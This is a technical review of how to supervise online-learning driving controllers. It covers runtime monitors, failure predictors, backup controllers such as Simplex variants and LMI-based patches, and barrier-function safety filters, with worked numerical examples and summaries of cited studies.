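A fault in an online learner begins in its parameters, so monitoring them might give a warning before the car moves wrongly. NASA engineers worked on this problem with an F-15 aircraft whose flight controller included a neural network that learned online. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that one aim was to stabilise the aircraft after failures such as a locked control surface. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*,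 Gupta and Schumann calculated a confidence interval around the network's output during operation, and a supervisor could treat a wide interval as a warning.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* applied separate checks to the inputs, learning and outputs of the F-15 system. A novelty detector flagged unfamiliar inputs and used their duration and degree to separate brief disturbances from failures. Lyapunov functions, which should shrink if learning is stable, tracked the learning updates. Each output had a confidence score.

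**Unfamiliar inputs.** A novelty monitor fits a probability model to the network's internal features on its training data, then raises an alarm when a new input has a low probability under that model. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared novelty monitors with other kinds on a fixed network that draws lane maps from camera images. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best novelty monitor scored 0.73. A monitor trained on the network's actual errors scored 0.78, and one that used only the finished lane map scored 0.825. Novelty is a weak signal partly because some unfamiliar roads are easy and some familiar ones are hard.

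Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in a fixed driving planner, where a failure meant a planned path that differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using the planner's internal features scored 0.868. One using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal features gave no clear improvement. This definition of failure depends on the planned path, which could have favoured the second monitor. They repeated the test with other definitions, such as contact with the road boundary, and the internal features still gave no clear improvement.

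After thousands of updates, an internal feature of an online learner may no longer represent what it did when engineers trained the monitor, whereas a lateral error of 0.6 metres means the same thing under the initial parameters θ₀ and the later parameters θ₃₆₀₀. Internal signals seem more useful for checking the updates, because the car's motion shows their effects only later.

**Parameter updates.** Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, gives an algorithm that tests each update before accepting it:

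1. Let the learner propose new parameters, θ′.
2. Measure the loss y(θ′) on a small, fixed set of examples that the learner doesn't train on. Or used 16.
3. Subtract ŷ, a moving average of the losses after earlier accepted updates.
4. If the difference is at most a tolerance ε, accept θ′ and update ŷ. Otherwise, restore the last accepted parameters, along with the optimiser's internal memory.

Or's experiments with the algorithm used an image classifier and a small text model, with 20 random seeds. At step 120 of 250, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Without the algorithm, the image classifier's loss jumped and recovered slowly. The algorithm limited the damage and brought training back to normal sooner. An online learner in a car could run the same test before any new parameters reached the steering, which would add the trial period that basic online learning lacks.

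The algorithm handles sudden damage better than slow drift. Or's bound on the total loss rises by ε with every update, so after an hour at one update per second it allows a loss up to 3,600ε above the starting value. The moving average slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the average drifts too. A second limit, measured from the loss of the version that passed the tests, would cap the total drift.

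The choice of examples matters too. A test set of recorded scenes could have passed some of the harmful updates in the *ContinualDrive* experiments.

Tracking the size of the parameters takes less computation. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) did this for image classifiers after freezing layers, removing weights or cutting the learning rate. In the small classifier, the change in the overall size of the weights from one update to the next was the best signal of these interventions within 5,000 updates, or 83 minutes at one update per second. The interventions restricted learning but did not make it harmful. Good and bad sets of parameters can also have the same overall size.

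### How well failure predictors work in driving

Several recent studies train a separate network to predict that a driving system is about to fail. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built one, FusionMonitor, for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested it in the CARLA simulator. FusionMonitor uses the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate whether the car will crash within three seconds. Neither Apollo nor FusionMonitor was learning during the tests.

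They compared it with time to collision, the RSS safe-distance rules, and SelfOracle, which flags camera images that a network reconstructs badly. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that each monitor caught at two target false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
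| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| FusionMonitor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

The results look better if one alarm before a crash counts as a detection, but random alarms can also meet that standard. By this measure, at the 5% setting, SelfOracle detected 97% of highway crashes and FusionMonitor 81%. Each highway crash had about 59 dangerous frames before it, so a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95%. SelfOracle's 97% is therefore weak evidence of skill. When Cheng and colleagues required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle detected 12% of the crashes and FusionMonitor 35%.

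With three alarms in a row at the 1% setting, FusionMonitor detected 33% of highway crashes and 83% of intersection crashes, on average about two seconds before the crash. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second and five seconds to stop from 30. Cheng and colleagues took their three-second window from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and say it doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

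They also searched the simulator for situations the predictor got wrong and retrained it on them before use. On highway crashes that the original had missed, the retrained predictor caught only 14% of dangerous frames at the 1% setting, up from 2%.

The percentage of frames with false alarms is a poor guide to how often a passenger would notice one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore grouped consecutive alarms into events. They tested four fixed planners on recorded real driving and counted a collision whenever a planned path came within a metre of another road user. Their better monitor detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes. It detected 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. Their test data covered only 50 minutes of driving, too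 little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

Alarms can still prevent crashes. In a simulator that recreates real scenes, Xiong and colleagues made the car brake to a stop at the monitor's first alarm. One planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. With a hand-written rule in place of the monitor, the rate was 33.3%. The rule compared the planned path with the planner's own predictions of other road users. The monitor almost eliminated collisions with stationary objects, but 56% of the head-on scenarios still ended in a crash. Every scenario was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm from needless braking.

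The recorded driving also showed how a planner's failure to detect an object can make its monitor less reliable. In 11% to 21% of the collisions, the planner had not detected the other object. When Xiong and colleagues held false positives at 10%, the simpler of the two monitors, which used only the planner's internal features, caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

*Centaur* (2025) comes closer to online learning because its driving model adjusts itself during use. Its uncertainty score identified 62.8% of the frames where the model would fail. Switching to a fallback when uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score with every uncertainty measure tested, but adjusting the model improved its safety scores. In one failed case, the adjustment could not correct a confident wrong prediction. A monitor that relies on uncertainty would also have trouble with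 this case.

### Detecting unsafe motion and diagnosing its cause

Detecting that a car is moving dangerously is easier than finding out why. A single limit on lateral error catches a bad policy, worn tyres and ice alike. To tell these causes apart, the monitor needs measurements that differ between them, and good driving provides few. A car holding a straight line at constant speed provides little information about its steering or grip. The better a controller steadies a machine, the less can be learned from its data about how the machine responds, a problem Lippi calls the "identifiability trap".

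Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, show the difference mathematically. In their problem, an unknown machine matches one of N models on a list, and each model has its own controller. A supervisor must find the right controller by trying them, although some would make the machine unstable. It tests for instability as follows:

1. Run one controller for a fixed number of steps, adding small random inputs.
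2. Estimate the starting state from the first few outputs, assuming that the controller's own model is correct.
3. Use that model to predict the last output.
4. If the real output differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, mark the controller as destabilising.

The test works because deviations compound when the system is unstable. A deviation that grows by 10% a step is about ten times as large after 24 steps, so even a rough threshold will usually detect it in time. Identifying the correct model takes a second test, which estimates the machine's response to the random inputs and compares it with the model's. The amount of data this test needs grows as 1/γ², where γ is the smallest difference between the models' responses, so halving γ quadruples the data needed.

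Sun and Jadbabaie prove that the instability test catches a destabilising controller with a probability of at least 2/5 per trial and rarely rejects the right one. With both tests, the supervisor finds the right controller in a number of steps that grows as N log² N, compared with N² for their earlier method. The proof assumes that:

- the machine is linear, its noise is Gaussian, and its true model is on the list;
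- with the right controller, the outputs reveal the state clearly enough;
- every unstable combination grows by at least a known factor per step;
- the models differ by at least γ;
- the supervisor may keep adding random inputs.

This result is theoretical, with one small simulation of 21 controllers and no vehicle. Tyres are not linear near their grip limit, and a policy that changes with every update isn't on any fixed list. The detection rate would also be too low for a car. A destabilising controller could have up to an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of passing five trials in a row while the deviation kept growing.

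A supervisor can often act without a diagnosis. If the backup controller can handle every likely cause, the supervisor can switch first and leave the explanation for later. It needs at least a rough diagnosis when different causes call for different responses, and it can get one by combining monitors:

- If the car nears the envelope but the residual is small, the car is obeying its commands and the commands are probably wrong. Replacing the learning controller should help.
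- If the residual is large, the car or the road has changed, and the backup must suit the new conditions.
- If the camera's lane position disagrees with an independent sensor, the estimated state may be wrong, and a backup that relies on the same camera would repeat the mistake.

A fuller diagnosis, such as which update or stored data caused the fault, can wait until the backup has control. It has to be finished before the learning controller drives again, because restoring older parameters can undo a bad update but will not fix a worn tyre.

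## Choosing the backup controller

When the monitor raises an alarm, the backup controller has to keep the car within its limits, often from a bad starting position. The backup can be as simple as a fixed braking command or as complex as a controller that is recalculated as the car drives. More complex backups handle more situations, but they are harder to verify and can reintroduce some of the uncertainty that the supervisor was meant to remove.

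### Braking to a stop

The simplest backup controller ends the trip by braking to a stop. Engineers can check it with basic physics. For example, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second stops in 75 metres. In Xiong and colleagues' simulated scenarios, braking alone prevented most of one planner's collisions.

Braking hard to a stop works less well if another vehicle is close behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that vehicle covers an extra 45 metres and hits the car. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would give the driver enough time, but the car would then need 225 metres to stop, and the road ahead may not be clear for that long.

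Bends are also a problem, because tyres share their grip between braking and turning. On snow, a car might have about 3 metres per second squared of grip in total. A bend with a radius of 100 metres, taken at 15 metres per second, uses 2.25 for turning and leaves about 2 for braking, because the two accelerations act at right angles. If the backup brakes at 3, the car slides wide. So even a braking backup has to steer, and it needs a rough estimate of the grip.

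Finally, a stopped car isn't necessarily safe. A car standing in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, for example, is not in a recoverable state. In such places the backup has to keep driving, at least until it reaches a safer place to stop.

### Fixed feedback around a known model

The simplest backup controller that can drive the car multiplies the car's deviation s by a fixed matrix F to get the command, u = Fs. For lane keeping, the steering angle is then a weighted sum of the lateral error and the heading error. Before release, engineers use a model of the car to choose F, and they can also calculate an ellipsoid of states from which the controller recovers. On the road, the controller needs only a few multiplications per cycle.

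The calculation applies to the car and the road in the model. Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it, and a command u changes it by bu, so the next deviation is x⁺ = 1.1x + bu. On a dry road b is 1, and the feedback u = −0.6x halves the deviation at every step. On ice b might be 0.1. The same feedback then gives x⁺ = 1.04x, so the deviation keeps growing.

A stronger gain, u = −6x, would halve the deviation again on ice, but only if the actuator can deliver such large commands. If u cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the largest recoverable deviation is 10 on the dry road and 1 on ice, whatever feedback is used. Real tyres are worse than this example, since steering beyond a certain angle reduces grip.

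### Learning the disturbance while driving

A more complex backup estimates the error in its model and corrects for it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues designed one for following other vehicles in *Incremental Bayesian Learning for Fail-Operational Control in Autonomous Driving* (2024). "Fail-operational" means the system keeps doing its job after a fault, whereas a fail-safe system may stop.

Their controller tries to hold a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 25 to 100 metres to the vehicle ahead. Let h be the gap minus 25 metres, so that h is negative when the car is too close. At each step, the controller has to satisfy h⁺ ≥ 0.95h, where h⁺ is the value of h at the next step. If h is 20, it can fall no lower than 19 in one step, so it never becomes negative. If h is −15, it has to rise to at least −14.25, so a car that is too close moves back towards the 25-metre gap.

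Fifty times a second, the controller solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It looks for the smallest driving or braking force that satisfies the gap rule and moves the car towards its target speed. The program allows violations of either requirement but penalises them, with a weight 10²⁰ times larger for the gap rule than for the speed requirement.

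The built-in model assumes constant rolling resistance, no air drag and a flat road. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, learns the remaining disturbance from data collected during the drive. It keeps only 20 data points, and a new point replaces the one least like it. It also updates its main matrix inverse instead of recalculating it, which reduces the work from order N³ to N² for N points.

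Zheng and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation of five vehicles in a line, four modelled as human-driven. In one run, the controlled car started 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead, with both at 18 metres per second, and recovered a safe gap in about 2.5 seconds. In another, vehicles ahead braked sharply between 3.5 and 5 seconds into the run. The controlled car slowed with them, kept its gap and still reached its target speed. Learning and optimisation together took about 7 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond cycle on average.

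The first run also shows a limit of the rule. To go from −15 to −14.25 in one step, the gap would have to open by 0.75 metres in 0.02 seconds, or 37.5 metres per second. Even if the car stopped dead, the gap would open at only 18 metres per second. The controller must have violated the rule at the start, so the guaranteed rate of recovery did not apply when recovery was most urgent. The second run was a weaker test of recovery. Zheng and colleagues call its starting gap too long to be safe, but the listed positions put the vehicles 95 metres apart, within the allowed range.

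Only the disturbance model learned in these tests. There was no separate learning controller, so the tests do not show what happens at a handover. The car also moved only along its lane and could not brake harder than 0.3 g, about a third of what a modern car can reach on a dry road.

### SL1-Simplex: a backup for changing road surfaces

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *SL1-Simplex*, built a backup for a problem that fixed feedback handles badly, which is a change of road surface. It controls the car's speed while limiting wheel slip, the difference between the speed of the car and the speed of the wheel's rim:

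s = |v − rω|

Here v is the car's speed, r is the wheel's radius and ω is its rate of rotation. A freely rolling wheel has no slip, and a locked wheel on a moving car has slip equal to v. In the experiment, the slip limit was 3.7 metres per second on dirt, 3.3 on grass and 2.7 on snow. The test vehicle's wheels had a radius of 9.75 centimetres, so at 10 metres per second, a wheel turning at 70 radians per second would have a slip of about 3.2 metres per second, which is acceptable on grass but too much on snow.

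The backup stores two linear models of wheel speed and car speed for each known surface, such as dry, wet, snowy or icy road. One applies when the car moves faster than the wheel rim, as in braking, and the other when the rim moves faster. Models for different surfaces use different values of k, a number that relates tyre friction to slip. Engineers measure k beforehand. Sensors identify the surface, and the backup loads the matching model, target speed and slip limit.

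On a surface with no stored model, the backup controller fits one to a short window of recent data. It holds the command constant during the window, so subtracting one measurement from another cancels the command's effect. This lets the controller estimate the car's own dynamics first, then estimate the command's effect from what those dynamics don't explain. Engineers can set the window's length in advance using a formula that relates the number of measurements to the model's accuracy and the confidence in it.

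**The L1 adaptive controller.** Even a good model leaves some error, which this controller cancels as the car drives. Its name refers to a mathematical norm used to analyse it. It works as follows:

1. A predictor uses the current model to calculate how the wheel speed and car speed should change.
2. An adaptation law compares the prediction with the measurements and adjusts its estimate of the missing effect, up to a fixed maximum.
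3. A low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate, so that the actuators don't chase noise.
4. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from its normal feedback command.

If a headwind slows the car by 0.3 m/s², the predicted speed exceeds the measured speed until the estimated disturbance reaches −0.3 m/s². The controller then commands an extra 0.3 m/s² of acceleration. The same mechanism can compensate for weak brakes or a worn engine, as long as the actuators have enough force left.

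While the high-performance controller is driving, the monitor runs a similar predictor and hands control to the backup if either of two triggers fires. The first fires when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a bound that scales with the measured speeds. Provably, this never happens if the real uncertainty stays within its assumed limits. The second fires when the state reaches the edge of the safety envelope and is moving outward. This means eᵀPe = θ and eᵀPė > 0, where e is the deviation from the target speeds, ė is its rate of change and θ is a threshold below 1.

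With the second condition added, the simple lane-keeping trigger would no longer fire when the car is already heading back towards the middle. If either trigger fires and the sensors don't recognise the surface, the backup also switches from a stored model to a learned one.

### What the AutoRally experiment tested

Mao and colleagues tested the backup on AutoRally, an open research platform based on a one-fifth-scale truck. They appear to have used AutoRally's simulator, because the paper describes "simulation vehicle parameters" measured from the physical truck. The truck drove straight on flat ground without its front brake.

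In the first test, the truck drove on grass with a target speed of 15 metres per second and a slip limit of 5. The backup learned a model from three seconds of data. Ordinary feedback based on that model lost control. With the L1 controller added, the truck reached its target speed and all four wheels stayed below the slip limit.

The second test went from dirt to grass to snow, the unforeseen surface. The target speed was 12 metres per second on dirt and 10 on grass. Seven metres before the snow, it dropped to 1 metre per second. The backup controller collected data during the first two seconds on the snow, learned a new model and raised the target to 3.9 metres per second. Slip stayed within the limits throughout. An L1 controller without model learning failed on the snow.

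These results suggest that both parts of the backup are useful, but the snow test was easy. Mao and colleagues assume that the sensors accurately detect the surface, so the truck slowed down before it reached the snow. A vehicle moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres while it collects two seconds of data, but at 30 metres per second it would travel 60 metres with a constant command and an unsuitable model. Black ice may not be visible far enough ahead for a car to slow down first.

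The slip limit was also too loose to reveal a problem at that speed. A fully locked wheel on a truck moving at 1 metre per second has a slip of 1, well within the limit of 2.7. The limit constrained braking only when the truck sped up.

The learned model was also rough. Its guarantee for snow allowed an error of up to 0.9, measured as a matrix norm, with 70% confidence. That is larger than either of the two coefficients describing how the wheel's speed changes (0.24 and −0.52), and the L1 controller had to compensate for any error in the model.

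No learning controller drove the truck in either test, so the experiments didn't test how well the two triggers work or how smooth the handover is. Mao and colleagues couldn't build the stored models from the truck's physics, because they lacked values such as the wheels' rotational inertia. They leave steering and full-size cars to future work.

### Recomputing the controller from the current state

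Instead of choosing a controller from a stored set, a backup can design a new one for the situation it is in. *Real-DRL*, which Mao and colleagues published in 2025, calls this a real-time patch. It starts when the state s reaches the trigger boundary:

1. Record the state at the trigger.
2. Set a goal nearer the centre by multiplying that state by a number χ between 0 and 1. On a real four-legged robot, χ was 0.3.
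3. Put the current state into the physical equations to get an up-to-date linear model, with matrices A and B.
4. Solve for a feedback gain F that brings the machine to the goal without breaking a limit.
5. Apply u = F(s − s*), where s* is the goal, until the state is back inside the trigger boundary.

Suppose a car triggers the patch 0.8 metres from the lane centre, pointing 0.05 radians outward. With χ at 0.3, the goal is 0.24 metres from the centre, pointing 0.015 radians outward. A nearby goal needs gentler commands than the lane centre would, and the linear model is more accurate over a short distance. But the car can't stay at this goal, because at 30 metres per second a heading of 0.015 radians takes it outward at 0.45 metres per second. The method would have to treat this drift as model mismatch, or the designer could set the goal's heading to zero.

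The model update in step 3 accounts for any variable in the state, such as speed. At twenty cycles a second, a heading error of 0.1 radians moves the car 15 centimetres sideways per cycle at 30 metres per second, but only 5 centimetres at 10 metres per second, and the new model would reflect the difference. It would not reflect ice, since the state doesn't include friction. To compensate for effects the model omits, Mao and colleagues add a correction much like that of the L1 controller. The backup compares each predicted state with the measured one, and if the difference exceeds the assumed bound, it adds a command to cancel as much of the difference as the actuators can.

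Step 4 uses **linear matrix inequalities** (LMIs). An LMI requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz is positive for every nonzero vector z, which makes it the matrix version of a positive number. LMI problems are convex, so a solver doesn't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, and standard methods solve them quickly.

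The patch's inequalities express four requirements:

- An ellipsoid around the goal fits inside the safe set.
- The state at the trigger is inside that ellipsoid.
- No command exceeds the actuators' limits while the state is in the ellipsoid.
- The deviation from the goal shrinks by a set factor at each step, apart from an allowance for model mismatch.

The last requirement isn't linear as it stands. If e is the deviation from the goal and V = eᵀPe measures its size, V shrinks by a factor α when αP − (A + BF)ᵀP(A + BF) is positive definite. This expression multiplies the unknowns F and P together. The trick is to solve for Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ instead. The requirement then becomes that a larger matrix, with αQ and Q on its diagonal and AQ + BR and its transpose off the diagonal, is positive definite. Every entry is now linear in Q and R, and the gain is F = RQ⁻¹. (The full version also makes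 one entry slightly smaller, to leave room for model mismatch.)

With a single state variable, we can check this by hand. In the earlier example, x⁺ = 1.1x + bu, with α = 0.9 and Q = 1, the matrix is positive definite if 0.9 is greater than (1.1 + bR)². Without control, R is 0 and the right side is 1.21, so the test fails. On the dry road, where b is 1, R = −0.6 gives 0.25 and passes. On ice, where b is 0.1, the same R gives 1.08 and fails, so the solver would have to choose a value below about −1.5.

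Mao and colleagues used α = 0.9 at 30 steps a second on the real robot. If the model were exact, V would fall to about 4% of its starting value in one second, and the deviation to about a fifth.

They also compared the updated model with a fixed one on a simulated four-legged robot walking over random stones. The backup with the updated model kept the robot safe even when it was kicked, while the backup with the fixed model could not keep it safe. They show this in a video and do not report the number of trials. In a separate simulated course, the backup alone reached all four waypoints in 55.5 seconds, compared with 45.3 seconds for the complete system, which used a trained learning controller as the primary. A backup can apparently complete the task alone, only more slowly, although neither result involves a car.

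### Solver times and running in parallel

A patch is useful only if it is ready in time. Mao and colleagues measured how long four computers took to solve the inequalities for the simulated robot, first with a Python program and then with one they wrote in C. The last column adds the distance a car would travel at 30 metres per second while the C program runs.

| Computer | Python | C | Distance travelled, C |
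|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 5.4 GHz | 49 ms | 14 ms | 0.4 m |
| Mini PC, 4.7 GHz | 62 ms | 33 ms | 1.0 m |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, 2.2 GHz | 138 ms | 36 ms | 1.1 m |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 1.5 GHz | 509 ms | 150 ms | 4.5 m |

The Jetson, a computer made for robots and vehicles, takes slightly longer than one cycle of a controller that runs 30 times a second to produce its first safe command. That is too long for a car already near the edge of its lane.

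Cao and colleagues therefore run the backup continuously in parallel with the learning controller. A separate process keeps solving the inequalities for the latest state, so a gain is ready when the trigger fires. SL1-Simplex keeps its model learning running in the background for the same reason. The drawback is that a processor works constantly on commands the car rarely uses.

Running the solver in parallel removes most of the delay, but just before a new solution arrives, the latest finished gain is still based on a state measured two solving times earlier. On the Jetson that is about 72 milliseconds, or 2 metres of travel at 30 metres per second. Cao and colleagues say they allow for delay in the inequalities.

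Solvers can also return unreliable solutions. Mao and colleagues found that the default solver in their Python software was unstable and that its accuracy varied between computers, so they replaced it. Cao and colleagues got more consistent solutions from MATLAB but rejected it for the real robot because exchanging data with MATLAB took too long. A supervisor should probably check each solution before using it, which is much quicker than finding one. It would also need a rule for when no solution exists, such as braking or keeping the last valid gain.

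### Whether the backup must be verified beforehand

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers verify the backup before release, which is possible when its gain is fixed. A real-time patch computes the gain while the car is driving, so engineers have to verify the method that produces it, including the solver and the assumed bound on model mismatch. A backup that learns its model on the road, as in SL1-Simplex, also depends on the quality of a few seconds of data.

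Black-box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues, drops the requirement for advance proof. It treats both controllers as unknown and checks the backup's plans instead. In each cycle:

1. The learning controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. From that state, the backup plans a sequence of commands that ends somewhere the car can stay safe, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder.
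4. The monitor checks every predicted state in the plan against the limits.
5. If the plan passes, the car carries out the learning controller's command, and the supervisor stores the plan. If not, the car follows the plan stored in the previous cycle.

By induction, a car that starts with a valid plan always has one and so stays safe, because it keeps the old plan until a new one has passed. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second and running twenty control cycles a second might store a five-second braking plan of 100 commands. If the learning controller proposes to accelerate towards a queue of traffic, and no plan from the resulting state would stop the car in time, the car starts the stored plan instead.

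A faulty backup in this scheme makes the car overly cautious but not dangerous. If the backup's plans keep failing the check, the monitor keeps rejecting the learning controller's commands, even good ones. The backup could therefore even be another neural network.

The safety proof now depends on the monitor, whose predictions have to cover everything the car and other road users might do. A plan that passed the check for a dry road may fail on unexpected ice. Feedback would at least respond to the growing error, which a stored list of commands cannot do. Checking a whole plan in every cycle also takes more computation than evaluating an ellipsoid.

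### Correcting the learning controller's command

All these backups replace the learning controller's command. A supervisor could instead leave the command in place and add a correction. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simulated robots with frozen trained policies. The command becomes a = π(s) + a_res, where π(s) is the frozen policy's output and a_res is the correction.

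Engineers first record how the robot moves under the policy when nothing is wrong. In operation, the corrector compares the joints' positions and speeds with this recording and learns to reduce the difference. A separate rule increases the correction's strength while the running average of the reward is clearly below its best level, and otherwise lets it decay towards zero. Caps on the strength and the learned weights limit the size of the correction. If a correction is needed for a long time, engineers can build it into the policy.

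Under moderate faults, the correction raised the total reward by about 66% on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and by 53% on a simulated humanoid. It helped less when the faults were severe.

This approach could work for a car with a weak steering motor. The learning controller would keep driving while the corrector added the missing steering.

The method is much less suitable when the learning controller is at fault. The recording comes from the policy itself, so the method assumes that the policy was right. It also blocks any correction that opposes the policy's command, so if a bad update made the controller steer towards the kerb, the corrector could not steer away. The corrector would also react slowly, because the average reward has to fall before the correction gains strength. Capping the size of corrections doesn't guarantee that they are safe, since a small steering change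 can take the car out of its lane at motorway speed.

Jayasinghe and colleagues kept the policy frozen during recovery. If the policy were still learning, it and the corrector would both adjust to remove the same error, and each adjustment would change the error the other had to correct. A designer who wants both a learning policy and a corrector would probably have to pause the policy's updates while the corrector is active, and keep a separate backup for when the car nears the limit of its safety envelope.

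## Deciding when to intervene and when to hand back control

Even with a good monitor and a good backup controller, a supervisor can fail by acting at the wrong time. It must intervene before the car reaches a state the backup can't recover from, but not so early that the backup drives most of the trip and the learning controller is of little use.

A supervisor can switch to the backup controller, filter the learning controller's command by changing it only as much as safety requires, or blend the two controllers' commands into a weighted average.

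### The last safe moment to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a broken-down lorry. The backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, to stop. A supervisor that waits until the gap is 33.3 metres will hit the lorry, because the monitor takes time to react and the brakes take time to respond. Say this takes 0.3 seconds in total. The learning controller is still driving during that time, and the supervisor has to assume the worst, which might be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared:

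1. In 0.3 seconds, the car travels 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.3 = 20.9 metres per second.
3. From that speed, the backup needs 20.9²/(2 × 6) = 36.4 metres to stop.

The supervisor therefore has to switch at about 42.5 metres. Assuming the worst about the learning controller adds only about 3 metres to the 39.3 metres needed if the car held its speed. The road surface matters much more. If it allows only 3 metres per second squared of braking, the last step takes 72.8 metres, and the supervisor must switch at about 79 metres.

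A supervisor that has no information about the road surface and always assumes poor grip would interrupt good driving. Suppose the learning controller brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and aims to stop 2 metres short of the lorry. The supervisor recalculates its switching distance as the car slows. If it assumes the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it never intervenes, but if it assumes 3, it takes over when the car has slowed to about 14 metres per second, even though the car would have stopped in time.

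Other traffic usually moves, which makes the switching point harder to calculate. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, a switching supervisor designed for moving traffic. A verified component switches between the main controller, which is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and a backup that uses velocity obstacles. The backup works out which velocities would cause a collision with each nearby vehicle if that vehicle kept its current velocity, then chooses one that avoids them all. For example, if a van 25 metres ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second, any speed above 21.25 metres per second would cause a collision within four seconds.

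Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and tested it on simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that it always kept the car safe without reducing performance, even when the policy might have led to an unsafe state. The policy had apparently finished learning before these tests. Velocity obstacles are also weakest when another driver brakes or swerves, because they assume that driver's velocity is constant.

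### Checking that a safe way out exists

A supervisor can also search for a safe way to continue and intervene when it finds none. Nezami, Männel and colleagues (2022), in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor*, built one with model predictive control, a method that plans a short sequence of commands, carries out only the first and then plans again. Every 0.1 seconds, their supervisor does the following:

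1. Predict where the main controller's command would take the car in one step.
2. From that state, search for ten further steps of steering and acceleration that avoid the obstacle without exceeding the car's limits.
3. If the search succeeds, carry out the main controller's command and store the first step of the new sequence.
4. If it fails, carry out the step stored in the previous cycle and give control to the backup.

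The supervisor plans with a linear model, which differs from the real car. Nezami and colleagues compared this model with a more realistic one over a grid of states and widened the obstacle in the supervisor's calculations to cover the sideways error they found.

They then simulated 64 scenarios, combining eight paths with eight speeds between 5 and 20 metres per second. The main controller was a fixed, non-learning path follower that would have hit the obstacle every time. The supervisor predicted the danger in every scenario. It usually intervened 1 to 2 metres, or one to four steps, before the last point at which its search could succeed. One step would have been ideal.

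Ten steps cover only one second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the supervisor relies on being able to steer around the obstacle. If traffic blocked the next lane, the supervisor could detect this too late to stop the car. Nezami and colleagues leave a mathematical safety guarantee to future work. The 64 scenarios can't show how often the supervisor would interrupt safe driving, because all were heading for a crash. In a separate run, the supervisor correctly let the path follower keep control when the path went around the obstacle in good time.

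### Filtering with a barrier function

A safety filter solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. If u_L is the learning controller's command, the filter chooses the command u that solves:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to u keeping the car safe.

If u_L is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged. The hard part is stating the safety condition in a form that a computer can check quickly.

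One method uses a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive number chosen by the designer. The gap rule in the car-following backup was a step-by-step version of this condition, which lets h fall more slowly as the car nears the edge. For the guarantee to hold, every state in the region needs at least one available command that meets the condition. For the car approaching the lorry, the filter works like this:

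1. Let d be the gap and v the speed, and define h = d − v²/12. This is the gap minus the distance needed to stop at 6 metres per second squared.
2. Calculate how an acceleration a changes h. The gap shrinks at a rate v and the stopping distance grows at va/6, so dh/dt = −v − va/6.
3. Substitute this into the condition and solve for a, which gives a ≤ 6(γh/v − 1).
4. If the learning controller's acceleration is within this limit, let it through. Otherwise, command the limit.

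The table shows the highest acceleration, in metres per second squared, that the filter would allow at 20 metres per second. Negative values mean braking.

| Gap | h | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 | 10 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 | 4 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 | −2 |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 | −6 |

If the learning controller never accelerates at more than 3, the filter with γ = 2 has no effect at 50 or 60 metres. It intervenes later than the filter with γ = 1 and then has to increase the braking more quickly. In both cases, the command changes more smoothly than with a switch, which could go from +3 to −6 in one cycle. (The example ignores the 0.3-second delay, which a real filter would have to include.)

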